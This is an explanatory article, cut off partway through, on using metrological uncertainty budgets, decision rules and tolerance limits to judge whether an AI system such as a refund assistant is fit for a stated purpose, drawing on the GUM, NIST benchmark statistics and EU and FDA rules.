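# Uncertainty budgets for judging whether an AI system is fit for a stated purpose

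## What an uncertainty budget is

An uncertainty budget is a table that accompanies a measurement result. It lists the sources of uncertainty in the result, estimates the size of each, and shows how they combine into a total uncertainty. Calibration and testing laboratories routinely draw up these tables, and their customers use the total to judge whether the result is good enough for their purpose. An uncertainty of a tenth of a millimetre in a length is acceptable for a door frame but probably not for a turbine blade.

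The practice belongs to metrology, the science of measurement. In 1977 the International Committee for Weights and Measures, the highest authority in the field, saw that national laboratories had no agreed way of expressing uncertainty and asked the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) to deal with the problem. The BIPM sent a questionnaire to 32 laboratories and received 21 replies. Almost all of the laboratories that replied wanted a single accepted procedure, but they did not agree on which. This work eventually led to the Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement (GUM), whose text is *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008) by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM). Eight international organisations work through the JCGM to maintain the GUM and the field's dictionary, the International Vocabulary of Metrology (VIM). The JCGM's *VIM definitions with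 informative annotations* has entries for "uncertainty budget" and for "target measurement uncertainty", the largest uncertainty that the intended use allows.

People who claim that an AI system is good enough for some job are in a similar position. They usually have a test score and several reasons to doubt it, and they must decide whether the doubt is small enough to go ahead. In the GUM, JCGM leaves it to other standards to settle how an uncertainty should count in deciding whether a course of action is safe, but it supplies the vocabulary and arithmetic for expressing that uncertainty.

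### The quantity, the error and the uncertainty

A measurand is the quantity that someone intends to measure, together with the conditions that define it. Greater accuracy requires specifying more of these conditions. JCGM gives the example of a steel bar about one metre long. "The length of the bar" is a sufficient definition for millimetre accuracy, but micrometre accuracy also requires stating the air pressure and the temperature, since steel expands as it warms. If the definition still allows several values, the resulting uncertainty is called definitional uncertainty, and a better instrument cannot remove it.

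Choosing the measurand takes more thought than it seems to. *The expression of uncertainty and confidence in measurement* (2024), a guide for laboratories from UKAS, the United Kingdom's accreditation body, uses the temperature of a room as its opening example. That might mean the temperature at one spot or the average at bench height, either at this moment or over a whole afternoon. These measurands have different uncertainties, so one must be chosen before its uncertainty can be evaluated.

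Error and uncertainty are also different. As Piano explains in *An Introduction to Measurement Uncertainty* (2026), error is the measured value minus the true value. Normally nobody knows the true value, so the error can't be calculated. Uncertainty is the spread of values that the measurer could reasonably assign to the measurand, given the evidence. A reading can have zero error by luck and still have a large uncertainty.

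Conversely, a result with a small and carefully evaluated uncertainty may still be far from the true value, which is a limitation of budgets. JCGM expects a laboratory to correct its result for every significant systematic effect it recognises. If a thermometer reads 0.2 °C too high, the laboratory subtracts 0.2 °C and enters only the uncertainty of that correction in the budget. An effect that nobody has recognised has no line in the table but still contributes to the error. The table also doesn't account for blunders such as a miscopied figure.

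The GUM lists ten common sources of uncertainty. Software testers would recognize several of them, including an incomplete definition of the measurand, a sample that does not represent the measurand as defined, personal bias in reading an instrument, and assumptions built into the method.

### Sizing each contribution

Information about these sources comes in many forms, so a laboratory first puts it on one scale by stating the doubt about each value as a standard deviation, called the standard uncertainty, u. A laboratory can estimate u in two ways.

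A Type A evaluation uses statistics on repeated observations. UKAS works through an example with five thermometer readings: 23.0, 23.4, 23.1, 23.6 and 22.9 °C. Their mean is 23.2 °C and their standard deviation, s, is 0.29 °C. The mean of n independent readings varies less than a single reading by a factor of √n, so the standard uncertainty of this mean is s/√n = 0.29/√5 = 0.13 °C.

A Type B evaluation uses any other information, such as a calibration certificate, a manufacturer's specification, a handbook, or past experience with similar equipment. Sometimes the calculation is a single division. For example, if a certificate gives the mass of a one-kilogram standard with an uncertainty of 240 micrograms "at the three standard deviation level", dividing by three gives a standard uncertainty of 80 micrograms.

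Often, though, we know only the limits of an error. A digital thermometer that displays steps of 0.1 °C could show 23.4 for anything from 23.35 to 23.45, so the rounding error lies within plus or minus a, where a is 0.05 °C. Since there is no reason to favour one value in that range over another, the natural assumption is a uniform distribution of width 2a. The variance of a uniform distribution is its width squared divided by 12, here 4a²/12 = a²/3. The standard uncertainty is the square root of that, a/√3, or about 0.029 °C for the thermometer. Where values near the middle are more likely than values near the edges, a triangular distribution may fit better, and the divisor becomes √6.

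JCGM does not rank Type A evaluation, which uses statistics, above Type B. A standard deviation from ten readings of a normally distributed quantity itself has a relative uncertainty of 24 per cent, and fifty readings still leave 10 per cent, so informed judgement from good records may be as reliable as a short series of observations. The letters record how an uncertainty was evaluated, not whether the effect behind it is random or systematic, and once both kinds of contribution are expressed as standard deviations, they are combined in the same way. No effect should be counted twice. For example, if the room's temperature drifts during the session and the drift already shows up in the scatter of the readings, it should not get a separate line in the budget.

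### Combining the contributions

The sensitivity coefficient, c, is the change in the result when one input changes by one unit. UKAS gives the example of calculating a flagpole's height from the distance to its foot and the angle to its top. At a distance of 7.0 m and an angle of 37°, the height is 5.275 m. Changing the distance by 0.1 m changes the height by 0.075 m, so the coefficient for distance is 0.75. Changing the angle by half a degree changes the height by 0.096 m, so the coefficient for angle is 0.192 m per degree. These coefficients are partial derivatives of the formula for the height. One can also find them without a formula, by changing one input, holding the rest constant and measuring the change in the output, which is useful for systems whose workings no one can write down.

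The GUM's combination law, which metrologists call the law of propagation of uncertainty, then gives the combined standard uncertainty u(y) of a result y that depends on inputs x₁, x₂ and so on:

u²(y) = Σ cᵢ² u²(xᵢ) + 2 Σ cᵢ cⱼ u(xᵢ) u(xⱼ) r(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The first sum runs over all the inputs, and the second runs over every pair of inputs, counting each pair once. The correlation between the two estimates in a pair is r, which ranges from −1 to +1. When the inputs are independent, every r is zero and the second sum disappears. The calculation is then to multiply each standard uncertainty by its coefficient, square the products, add them and take the square root.

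The simple recipe can understate uncertainty when errors are correlated. JCGM gives the example of a laboratory that calibrates ten resistors of 1,000 ohms against the same reference resistor, which has a standard uncertainty of 0.1 ohm, and then connects them in series. If the ten errors were independent, the uncertainty of the total would be 0.32 ohm. But an error in the reference shifts all ten resistors in the same direction, so every r is +1 and the correct uncertainty is 1 ohm, about three times as large. One remedy is to give the shared influence its own line in the budget, so that the remaining contributions are independent.

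The law is also limited because it treats the relation between inputs and result as a straight line near the estimates. Where the relation curves strongly, the calculation needs extra terms, or a simulation that draws random values for the inputs and records the spread of the results. JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026) records that an amendment to the GUM's treatment of those extra terms went out for its last round of comment in December 2025.

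A band of one standard uncertainty, u, either side of the result covers about 68 per cent of a normal distribution. For most practical purposes people want more coverage, so they multiply u by a coverage factor k and report the expanded uncertainty, U = ku. With k = 2, the band covers about 95 per cent. A safety-critical use may need a larger k, but JCGM cautions that levels of confidence close to 100 per cent are rather uncertain, because they depend on the extreme tails of the distribution, which are the least well known.

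UKAS advises laboratories not to inflate the inputs to the budget as a safety factor, because the stated 95 per cent would then be false. The laboratory first makes a realistic estimate, with a suitable coverage factor k, and then adds any allowance for risk openly. One such allowance is a guard band, which sets the acceptance limit some distance inside the tolerance.

### A thermometer reading, worked through

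Suppose a technician takes nine readings of a room's temperature at one spot with a digital thermometer, and they average 23.40 °C. Three independent sources of uncertainty matter. An error of one degree from any of them changes the result by one degree, so every sensitivity coefficient is 1.

| Source | Information available | Conversion | Standard uncertainty (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Nine readings, standard deviation 0.15 °C | 0.15/√9 | 0.050 |
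| Calibration | Certificate gives ±0.10 °C with k = 2 | 0.10/2 | 0.050 |
| Resolution | Display steps of 0.1 °C, hence ±0.05 °C | 0.05/√3 | 0.029 |
| Combined | | √(0.050² + 0.050² + 0.029²) | 0.076 |
| Expanded, k = 2 | | 2 × 0.076 | 0.15 |

The technician reports 23.40 °C ± 0.15 °C, with k = 2. Simply adding the three contributions would have given 0.129 °C instead of 0.076 °C, which would overstate the uncertainty because independent errors rarely all have the same sign.

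Squaring also means that the largest contributions dominate. Eliminating the display's rounding would lower the combined figure only from 0.076 to 0.071, while halving the calibration uncertainty would lower it to 0.063. Laboratories get much of the practical value of a budget from comparisons like this, which show where further effort would reduce uncertainty most.

Whether an uncertainty of 0.15 °C is small enough depends on what the temperature is used for. It is far smaller than necessary for keeping the people in the room comfortable. But a steel gauge block, which workshops use as a standard of length, expands by about 11.5 millionths of its length per degree. The length of a 100 mm block changes by roughly 0.17 micrometres over 0.15 °C, so a laboratory that has to certify such blocks to a tenth of a micrometre could not use this thermometer.

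### The dispute over the definition

Metrologists are debating how to define "uncertainty". The 2008 VIM defines it as a "non-negative parameter" that describes the spread of the values attributed to the measurand. Two JCGM working groups have proposed replacing this with "doubt about the value of the measurand that remains after making a measurement" (BIPM, *Webinar explores future definition of ‘measurement uncertainty’*, 2025). Bich (2025), in *Measurement uncertainty*, defended the change, arguing that the old definition is too close to that of standard uncertainty and that newer kinds of measurement, including some that involve AI, need a more general one.

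Mari, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *What is measurement uncertainty?*, object that the proposed wording turns uncertainty from a mathematical entity into a psychological one and ties it to a true value that people generally cannot know. The wording omits "true" only because its drafters thought the word redundant, according to a JCGM (2025) note. Mari and colleagues add that most everyday measurands have some definitional uncertainty, so they have no single true value to have doubts about.

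In a poll at the webinar, about two thirds of some 450 respondents favoured the new definition, while half said they needed more justification for it. According to JCGM, the vocabulary group has since kept the old definition in its third draft of the next VIM. The arithmetic of a budget is the same under both definitions, but the objection about definitional uncertainty has some merit for AI systems, because their purposes are seldom described precisely enough to determine a single value.

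### From a temperature to a failure rate

In AI evaluation, a model is the trained network that turns an input, such as a written request, into an output. A scaffold, which many sources call a harness, is the software around a model that gives it instructions and tools and runs it in a loop. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. A judge is the model or person that scores a system's outputs in a test. If one judge scores every task, its mistakes can affect all the scores, much as the reference resistor's error affected all ten of its copies.

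A single test outcome is hard to handle in metrology because it is a category, pass or fail, and has no magnitude. *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* (Bilson, Cox and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for classifiers, models that assign an input to one of several classes. Most of its authors work at the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the United Kingdom's measurement institute. The VIM calls a class such as "forest" or "cropland" a nominal property. It excludes such properties from measurement, and the GUM has no method for stating their uncertainty.

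Bilson and colleagues propose that a classifier should give a probability for every class rather than only name the most likely one. These probabilities express the uncertainty of a classification, as a distribution of values does for a temperature, and can be used in later calculations. Summarizing them in a single number is harder. For a two-class case with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, the seven statistics they compare give uncertainties from 0.33 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1.

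Their framework deals with doubt about one output, but a claim of fitness for a purpose usually concerns how often a system goes wrong across a great many outputs. When a phenomenon can appear only as a distribution of values, the GUM treats the quantities that describe the distribution as the measurands. Passes and failures across a defined population of tasks form such a distribution, and a single number, the probability of failure, describes it. A failure rate can therefore be a measurand even though no single outcome is one. This is an inference, since JCGM wrote the clause with physical quantities in mind, but it seems fair because a failure rate has a true zero and doubling it doubles the expected number of failures.

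If each failure scores 1 and each pass scores 0, the mean score is the observed failure rate. If a system fails 20 of 400 tasks drawn independently from the population, the rate is 0.05, and its Type A standard uncertainty is √(0.05 × 0.95/400), or about 0.011.

That figure covers only the random variation from sampling within one population. In a case study where the population changed, Bilson and colleagues trained a land-cover classifier on a tenth of their satellite pixels from an area of Scotland in 2020. It misclassified 1.2 per cent of the remaining 2020 pixels and 5.7 per cent of pixels from 2021. With some 170,000 pixels in each test, the formula above would put the standard uncertainty of the first figure at about 0.03 percentage points, though neighbouring pixels may be too alike for the formula to hold exactly. A user could not have foreseen the 2021 error rate from that uncertainty.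 The two error rates are different measurands, and a budget for one is of little use for judging the other unless it includes a line for the change of year.

### Who has asked for metrology in AI evaluation

Several institutions want AI evaluation to adopt these habits, but so far they have mostly posed the problem. One example is *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post by Keller, Steed and Bergman for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They complain that many evaluations do not state precisely what they have measured, and that some reports of benchmark results leave out even error bars. The post lists open questions without answering them. The one closest to an uncertainty budget is how evaluators should "identify, quantify, and communicate sources of uncertainty in an evaluation setup".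 Others are when AI systems can reliably serve as judges, and how well tests before deployment predict what happens after it.

The Singapore Consensus, a 2025 statement of AI safety research priorities by an international group of researchers, includes better metrology in risk assessment to make measurements precise and repeatable.

In *Metrological foundations for benchmarking the performance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), EURAMET, the association of Europe's national metrology institutes, invites proposals for a project of up to three years, with at most €2.6 million from the EU. Applicants are to develop a harmonised framework for assessing the uncertainty of AI outputs and the quality of the data behind them, and to demonstrate it on at least three uses, such as dose calculation in radiotherapy or autonomous driving. They are also to develop a general method of assessing the risk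 of wrong decisions. The results are meant to prepare for a future extension of the GUM, which implies that EURAMET does not think the present GUM is sufficient. JCGM's working group on the GUM is at an earlier stage. It held a workshop on AI in November 2025, and the main points JCGM records are the need for a shared terminology, the value of metrological principles for assuring the quality of AI data and results, and the relevance of uncertainty to classification.

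NPL has gone furthest towards a usable method, with the classification framework of Bilson and colleagues. That framework needs a fixed list of classes and a probability for each, so it does not obviously extend to a model in a scaffold that spends an hour on an open-ended task. Adel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) wrote a broader NPL guide, *Characterising and Testing the Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, in which they ask developers to report how uncertain each prediction is and to check the stated probabilities against observed frequencies. They also hold that an evaluation should be fit for purpose and match the setting in which the system will work. In their example of a model for clinical use, a clinician specifies the required accuracy and the test establishes whether the model reaches it. They leave it to the clinician to work out that figure from the medical purpose.

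## Turning the purpose into something measurable

Before people can set a required accuracy, they have to decide what quantity it applies to. They usually state a purpose as a sentence about use, such as "the assistant handles refund requests reliably", which could describe many different failure rates. To get a measurand, they have to pick one of those rates and write down the conditions under which it applies.

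Suppose the sentence comes from the manager of an online shop. The assistant is a model in a scaffold that lets it read customers' emails, look up orders, apply the shop's refund policy and pay refunds. The shop and its numbers are invented, but most deployments raise the same questions.

### What has to be fixed

A demand is one complete request or case that the deployed system must handle. For the shop, a demand could be a single email or a whole case, from the customer's first email until the case closes. If every case takes three replies, and each reply independently has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong, 5.9 per cent of cases contain a wrong reply (1 − 0.98³). Customers want the whole case settled properly, so the case is the better unit.

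The failure criterion is the rule for deciding whether the system failed on a demand. "Reliably" is too broad to check. Hollek, Zargham and Kumar (2026), in *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology*, break each broad requirement into acceptance criteria. Their hypothetical example is a public chatbot that must not increase transmission during a measles outbreak. One criterion under that requirement is that the chatbot must ask about a patient's vaccination status if it is unknown. An expert can check a single response against this criterion and answer yes, no or "cannot be determined". When someone asks whether public transport is safe, the chatbot recommends hand-washing and avoiding people who look ill. The response fails this criterion because it does not ask about vaccination, and it fails a second because it ignores airborne spread.

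The shop could replace "reliably" with two such questions. Did the customer receive the amount that the written policy requires, and was everything the assistant told them about the policy true? A case fails if either answer is no. The shop also needs a rule for cases that graders cannot decide. If 2 cases in 100 fail and 3 others are undecided, the failure rate in the sample could be anywhere from 2 to 5 per cent. The pass-or-fail criterion counts a one-euro error the same as a thousand-euro error, so a shop that worries about large losses should define a separate measurand for them.

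The shop must also specify who uses the system, because customers who write in English about a single order are probably easier to serve than people who try to talk the assistant into refunds they are not owed. The shop must name the model version and describe the scaffold too, including the instructions, the tools and any limit on payments. The same model with a different order-lookup tool is a different system, so a test of one is only indirect evidence about the other.

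Human review changes the quantity again. Suppose the assistant alone gets 4 per cent of cases wrong, and staff check a quarter of those cases and correct 80 per cent of the ones they check. The failure rate after review is 4 × (1 − 0.25 × 0.8) = 3.2 per cent. The 4 per cent figure is probably more useful to the developer, and the 3.2 per cent figure is probably more useful to the shop.

That leaves the period and the operational profile. The period matters because policies change, suppliers update their models and customers ask for different things at different times of year. The operational profile, a term from software reliability engineering, gives the probabilities of the different kinds of demand that the system will meet in use. If kind i makes up a share pᵢ of the demands, and the system fails on a fraction fᵢ of that kind, the overall failure rate is

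F = Σ pᵢ fᵢ

Say the assistant fails on 1 per cent of cases about late deliveries, 2 per cent about unwanted goods and 12 per cent about damaged goods.

| Mix of cases | Late | Unwanted | Damaged | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 60% | 30% | 10% | 2.4% |
| After Christmas | 30% | 50% | 20% | 3.7% |
| Test set with equal numbers of each | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 5.0% |

The assistant is the same in all three rows. The formula also gives the sensitivity coefficients for an uncertainty budget, since the coefficient of each fᵢ is its share pᵢ. An error of one percentage point in the failure rate for damaged goods changes the overall rate by 0.1 percentage points in autumn and 0.2 after Christmas. Correcting a test result when the tested mix differs from the actual mix is a separate problem, but it requires writing down the actual mix first.

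### The manager's claim, rewritten

| Element | In the manager's claim | In the measurand |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | "refund requests" | One refund case, from the customer's first email until the case closes |
| Failure | "reliably" | The customer receives an amount other than the one the written policy requires, or the assistant misstates the policy |
| Users | Not stated | Customers in Ireland who write in English, including any who claim refunds they are not owed |
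| Version and scaffold | "the assistant" | The model version, instructions, order lookup and payment tool in place on 1 January, unchanged |
| Human review | Not stated | Staff approve every refund above €200 before payment, and outcomes count after that check |
| Period | Not stated | Cases opened from 1 January to 31 March |
| Operational profile | Not stated | 30% late, 50% unwanted and 20% damaged goods, from last year's records for the same months |

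The measurand is the probability that a case fitting this description fails. The manager is then claiming that this probability is below some limit, which the shop still has to choose.

Some doubt will remain about what is being measured. If careful readers of the refund policy disagree about the amount due in 1% of cases, the failure rate has a definitional uncertainty of up to about one percentage point, which only a clearer policy would reduce. A table like this is much harder to fill in for some purposes, such as "be a useful assistant for our staff".

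### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

The choice of quantity affects the uncertainty as well as the value. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) show this for ordinary benchmark scores in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3). They distinguish two measurands that evaluators often treat as the same. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the questions in the benchmark, while generalized accuracy is its performance on all potential questions similar to those.

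The same average score can serve as the estimate of both, but its uncertainty depends on which one the evaluator means. Suppose a benchmark has n questions and the evaluator runs each of them k times. Call W the average variance of the model's results when it repeats the same question, and B the variance between questions in its probability of answering correctly. If the questions are independent draws from the wider population, the standard uncertainties are given by

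u²(benchmark accuracy) = W/(nk)

u²(generalized accuracy) = B/n + W/(nk)

For example, a model might always get 70 per cent of a benchmark's 200 questions right, always get 10 per cent wrong, and get the other 20 per cent right half the time. Its accuracy would be 80 per cent. W, the average variance between repeated answers to the same question, would be 0.05, and B, the variance between questions in the chance of a right answer, would be 0.11.

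| Runs per question | Uncertainty of benchmark accuracy (percentage points) | Uncertainty of generalized accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.3 |

With enough runs, the evaluator can measure the benchmark accuracy as precisely as they like. But the uncertainty of the generalized accuracy never falls below 2.3 points, because repeating the same 200 questions gives no information about how the model would do on others. Reducing it further requires more questions. The evaluator also needs to run questions more than once to separate W from B.

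Keller and colleagues tested their methods on simulated data and on the results of 22 frontier language models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. Many evaluators divide the standard deviation of the question scores by √n. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, this gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but unnecessarily wide ones for benchmark accuracy. The summary also notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A buyer who chooses between them by benchmark accuracy may therefore be relying on a difference that depends on which questions the benchmark happened to include.

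The report also applies generalized linear mixed models, which are widely used elsewhere in statistics but seldom in AI evaluation. The simplest such model sets the log-odds of a correct answer equal to the system's ability minus the question's difficulty, and treats the difficulties as random draws from a common distribution. When the model fits the data well, its estimates of generalized accuracy are similar to the simple average but have narrower intervals. It requires more assumptions than the simple average does, although evaluators can check some of them against the data.

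Mixed models also separate variation between questions from variation within each question. A group of the tested AI models averaged roughly 83 per cent on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one on word problems about small tables and the other on whether arguments are logically valid. NIST found that results on the table task were more consistent within each question than on the logic task, but varied more from question to question. This matters in use because asking again can sometimes reveal an inconsistent answer but not a consistent error.

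On GPQA-Diamond, the difficulty that question writers assigned was only weakly related to the estimated difficulty for the models. Perhaps different questions are hard for people and for models, or perhaps the labels were poor even for people. Either way, when drawing up its operational profile, the shop should be cautious about grouping cases by how hard its staff find them.

### Why neither accuracy is success in a deployment

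Generalized accuracy measures performance on a wider population of questions like those in the benchmark, which may not be the questions a deployer cares about. The shop's customers, for example, do not send graduate-level chemistry questions. Benchmark writers also don't usually draw their questions at random from a defined population, so the interval refers to a population that nobody has listed. Even a benchmark about refunds would normally leave out the shop's own tools, the customer's follow-up emails and the staff who approve large payments.

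An average over questions also implies an operational profile in which every question has equal weight. *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations* (2024) proposes that evaluators state exactly which quantity they intend to estimate. It discusses a benchmark for following formatting instructions, with 494 items covering 248 types of format, or about two per type. A company that needs only one of those formats would learn very little from the overall mean about how well a system handles it.

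Some evidence suggests that the gap matters in practice. Princeton University's comment to NIST, *NIST benchmark reliability*, draws on more than 500 benchmark runs of 14 frontier models and argues that evaluators should aim for reliability as well as accuracy. The researchers consider their findings preliminary but consistent with field reports that agents do less well in deployment than on benchmarks. The runs cover only a limited set of benchmarks.

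### Purposes that regulators require

The European Union's AI Act requires some developers to state a system's purpose and test against it. Article 3 defines the intended purpose as the use that the provider intends, "including the specific context and conditions of use". The provider is the company or body that puts the system on the market. It specifies the purpose in its instructions, technical documentation, and promotional and sales materials, so a loose claim in an advertisement could widen the purpose it is held to. Article 3 also defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose.

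For high-risk systems, Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires "an appropriate level of accuracy", and providers must declare that level and its metrics in the instructions for use. Article 13 requires the instructions to also cover human oversight measures, any known circumstances that may affect the expected accuracy and, when appropriate, performance for particular groups of people. Article 9 requires providers to test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose.

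These duties cover several rows of the shop's table, more than most benchmark reports do. But neither Article 13 nor Article 15 expressly requires providers to state the uncertainty of the declared accuracy or the operational profile behind it, so two providers could both declare 95 per cent after very different tests. Recital 74 of the Act does, however, cite EU law on measuring instruments and encourage the Commission to work with metrology bodies on ways of measuring AI systems.

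The accuracy duty does not yet apply. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for high-risk systems in areas such as employment, education and credit assessment, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed it, as the National Law Review explains. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for these systems, which Annex III lists, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products under Annex I. The shop's refund assistant would probably fall under neither annex. Bertuzzi (2025), in *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden*, points out that general-purpose systems are an awkward fit for rules based on intended purpose, and some of their providers already exclude high-risk uses in their terms.

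The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a narrower concept, the context of use, in *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), which concerns AI models that produce evidence about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. A company first defines the question it wants to answer and then the context of use, which is the model's specific role and scope in answering that question. For a model that sorts reports of side effects, the context of use might state whether the model makes the final classification or only decides which reports a person reads first. The company then assesses the risk of using the model, plans how to establish its credibility, carries out the plan, documents the results and any deviations, and decides whether the model is adequate for that context of use.

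The FDA uses "credibility" to mean trust, based on evidence, in a model's performance for a particular context of use. It took the main ideas behind the first three steps from an American Society of Mechanical Engineers standard for physics-based models of medical devices. The context of use is specific to one question, so it is closer to a measurand than the EU's intended purpose, which a provider may declare once for customers with quite different operational profiles.

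The FDA document is still a draft, as far as the public record shows. The agency issued it for comment in January 2025, and FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still described it as a draft in mid-2026. In July, Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that senior staff turnover had made the pace of the agency's AI strategy uncertain. A final version would contain recommendations, which companies could depart from if they complied with the underlying law in another way.

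### Methods for specifying the context

Someone still has to find out how the system will be used, and the people who know are often spread across an organisation. In *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026) propose a process for collecting this knowledge. A team interviews decision-makers, users and people whom the system will affect, reads internal documents, and turns their concerns into defined properties that an evaluator can observe. The team records these properties in a Context Brief, along with the workflow, the constraints, the main uncertainties and the evidence needed. It also identifies what an evaluator can learn from the model's outputs alone and what requires watching the system in use.

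In the example brief, a rail operator with 1,000 employees wants AI to rank applicants for safety-critical control jobs. Recruiters may accept or override the ranking, but they work under time pressure and increasingly trust the top-ranked candidates by default. The brief lists how often recruiters override the system, and whether anyone records it, as open questions. The human review row of a measurand can't be filled in without those details. If nobody records overrides, nobody can estimate what share of the ranking's errors the recruiters correct.

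Holmes and colleagues name properties to measure, such as productivity and over-reliance, and suggest indicators for each, but leave the final metrics to the evaluators. Hollek and colleagues go further and define criteria that graders can apply. Before testing, their experts declare the operating environment (who uses the system, how, and what is out of scope) and the range of acceptable behaviour. The experts also give each criterion a weight that reflects the consequences of failure. Coverage is the total weight of the criteria on which the evaluation reached a recorded judgment, divided by the total weight of all applicable criteria. With weights of 3, 1 and 1, reaching a judgment on only the first two criteria gives a coverage of 80 per cent. Hollek and colleagues report coverage separately from the results because a system could pass every test it was given while most of the declared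 range went untested.

That separation is useful, but their main performance figure is the share of tested criteria that the system passed, which is not yet the kind of failure rate the shop needs. A system that passes nine criteria in ten may fail on far more or far less than a tenth of its demands, depending on how often each criterion comes into play. They also report the figure as an exact count, without error bars. Yet each verdict may rest on a sample of prompts, which they acknowledge carries sampling error, so another sample could reverse some verdicts. Putting their criteria into a budget would require an operational profile and an uncertainty for each pass rate.

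Two NIST drafts from 2026 give more general guidance. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January) puts defining objectives and selecting benchmarks before running tests. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (August) describes a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own objectives. Comments on the August draft closed in October.

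There is little evidence that these methods improve evaluations. The rail operator and the measles chatbot are hypothetical, although the chatbot example uses facts from a real 2019 outbreak. NIST also illustrates its framework with a constructed example. Holmes and colleagues leave trials in real deployments to future work. They warn that many organisations lack the necessary skills, and that the internal documents the process depends on are often incomplete or out of date. A convincing trial would evaluate the same system with and without a specified context, then compare both predictions with the failure rate in use. Until someone runs such a trial, the best argument for these methods is that they make people write down conditions that a benchmark score doesn't reflect, such as the recruiters' habits.

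## Setting the tolerance, the decision rule and the allowed uncertainty

The shop now has a measurand, the probability that a refund case fails between January and March. It has to set three more things before it tests the assistant. The tolerance limit is the highest failure rate it will accept. The decision rule is how it will account for uncertainty when it declares a pass or a fail. The target uncertainty is the largest uncertainty at which the test could still support a decision. If the shop sets these after it has seen the score, it can almost always find a limit and a rule under which the assistant passes.

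### Where a tolerance limit comes from

One way to set the limit is to work from the harm that failures do. If the shop can bear an average loss of L per case, and a failure costs h on average, the highest acceptable failure rate is L/h. Suppose a failed case costs €30 in wrong payments, staff time and lost business, and the shop is willing to lose €1.50 per case because the assistant saves more than that in wages. The limit is then 1.50/30, or 5 per cent. The average cost h is hard to estimate when a few failures are very expensive. If one failure in a hundred cost €3,000 instead of €30, the average would double to about €60 and the limit would fall to 2.5 per cent. Catastrophic failures may be too rare to appear in any test, so they need a separate argument in an assurance case.

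Another way to set the limit is to require the assistant to do at least as well as the people it replaces. If staff get 4 per cent of cases wrong, the limit is 4 per cent. The comparison is fair only if the same failure criterion and the same mix of cases apply to both. The staff's rate is also uncertain. If it comes from 16 failures in 400 cases, its standard uncertainty is about 1 percentage point. JCGM 106 (2012), the international guide to using uncertain measurements in pass-or-fail decisions, treats tolerance limits as fixed constants. The shop can therefore either adopt 4 per cent as a policy or redefine the measurand as the difference between the assistant's failure rate and the staff's, with a limit of zero. If each rate has an independent uncertainty of 1 point, the difference has an uncertainty of 1.4 points.

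Matching the staff's average may still not be enough. Different employees make different mistakes, but an assistant that misreads one clause of the policy will probably misread it in every case that depends on that clause.

The law sometimes sets the limit. One of JCGM's examples is a regulation that allows at most 10 nanograms of mercury per litre of waste water. The EU AI Act leaves providers to set the limit themselves. Consumer law may specify what the shop owes each customer, but that does not establish an acceptable error rate.

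Later checks can justify a looser limit on the assistant's failure rate before review. If checks catch a fraction d of failures before they do harm, and the shop tolerates a failure rate T after the checks, it can tolerate T/(1 − d) before them. With T at 4 per cent and staff catching a fifth of the failures, the limit before review is 5 per cent. If tired reviewers catch only a tenth, an assistant at that limit has a failure rate of 4.5 per cent after review, which exceeds T. Customers are an unreliable check, since few complain about receiving too much. The shop must also avoid counting a check twice. Its measurand already counts outcomes after staff have approved the large refunds, so the shop can't loosen the limit for the same approvals.

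These methods can give different tolerances. For the shop, the tolerance is 5 per cent if it is based on harm and 4 per cent if it is based on the staff's record. Suppose the manager picks 5 per cent because the savings justify slightly more mistakes than staff make now, though customers might not agree.

### Who should choose it

JCGM calls choices of limits "business or policy decisions" that depend on the consequences of falling short. That is a good reason for the people who would bear those consequences, or someone who represents them, to have the main say. In the shop, this means the manager and someone who represents customers. In a hospital, it means clinicians and patients. Where the harm falls on strangers, it probably means a regulator.

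The developer's choice of threshold is weak on its own. Developers seldom know how much a failure would harm a particular customer or which checks follow, they gain from a pass, and they may already have seen the results when they choose. They do know what is achievable, so the customer should consult them. Accredited laboratories work in a similar way. Under UKAS's *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2024), if a test standard contains no decision rule, the laboratory has to agree on one with its customer when they review the contract.

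### The probability of being within tolerance

After the test, the shop has an estimate y of the failure rate and a standard uncertainty u. JCGM describes what is then known about the true value as a probability distribution, often a normal distribution with mean y and standard deviation u. The conformance probability is the share of that distribution on the acceptable side of the limit. For an upper limit T it is

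p = Φ((T − y)/u)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z. With a limit of 5 per cent, the formula gives these values:

| Measured failure rate | Conformance probability, u = 1 point | Conformance probability, u = 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 97.7% | over 99.9% |
| 4% | 84.1% | 97.7% |
| 4.5% | 69.1% | 84.1% |
| 5% | 50% | 50% |
| 6% | 15.9% | 2.3% |

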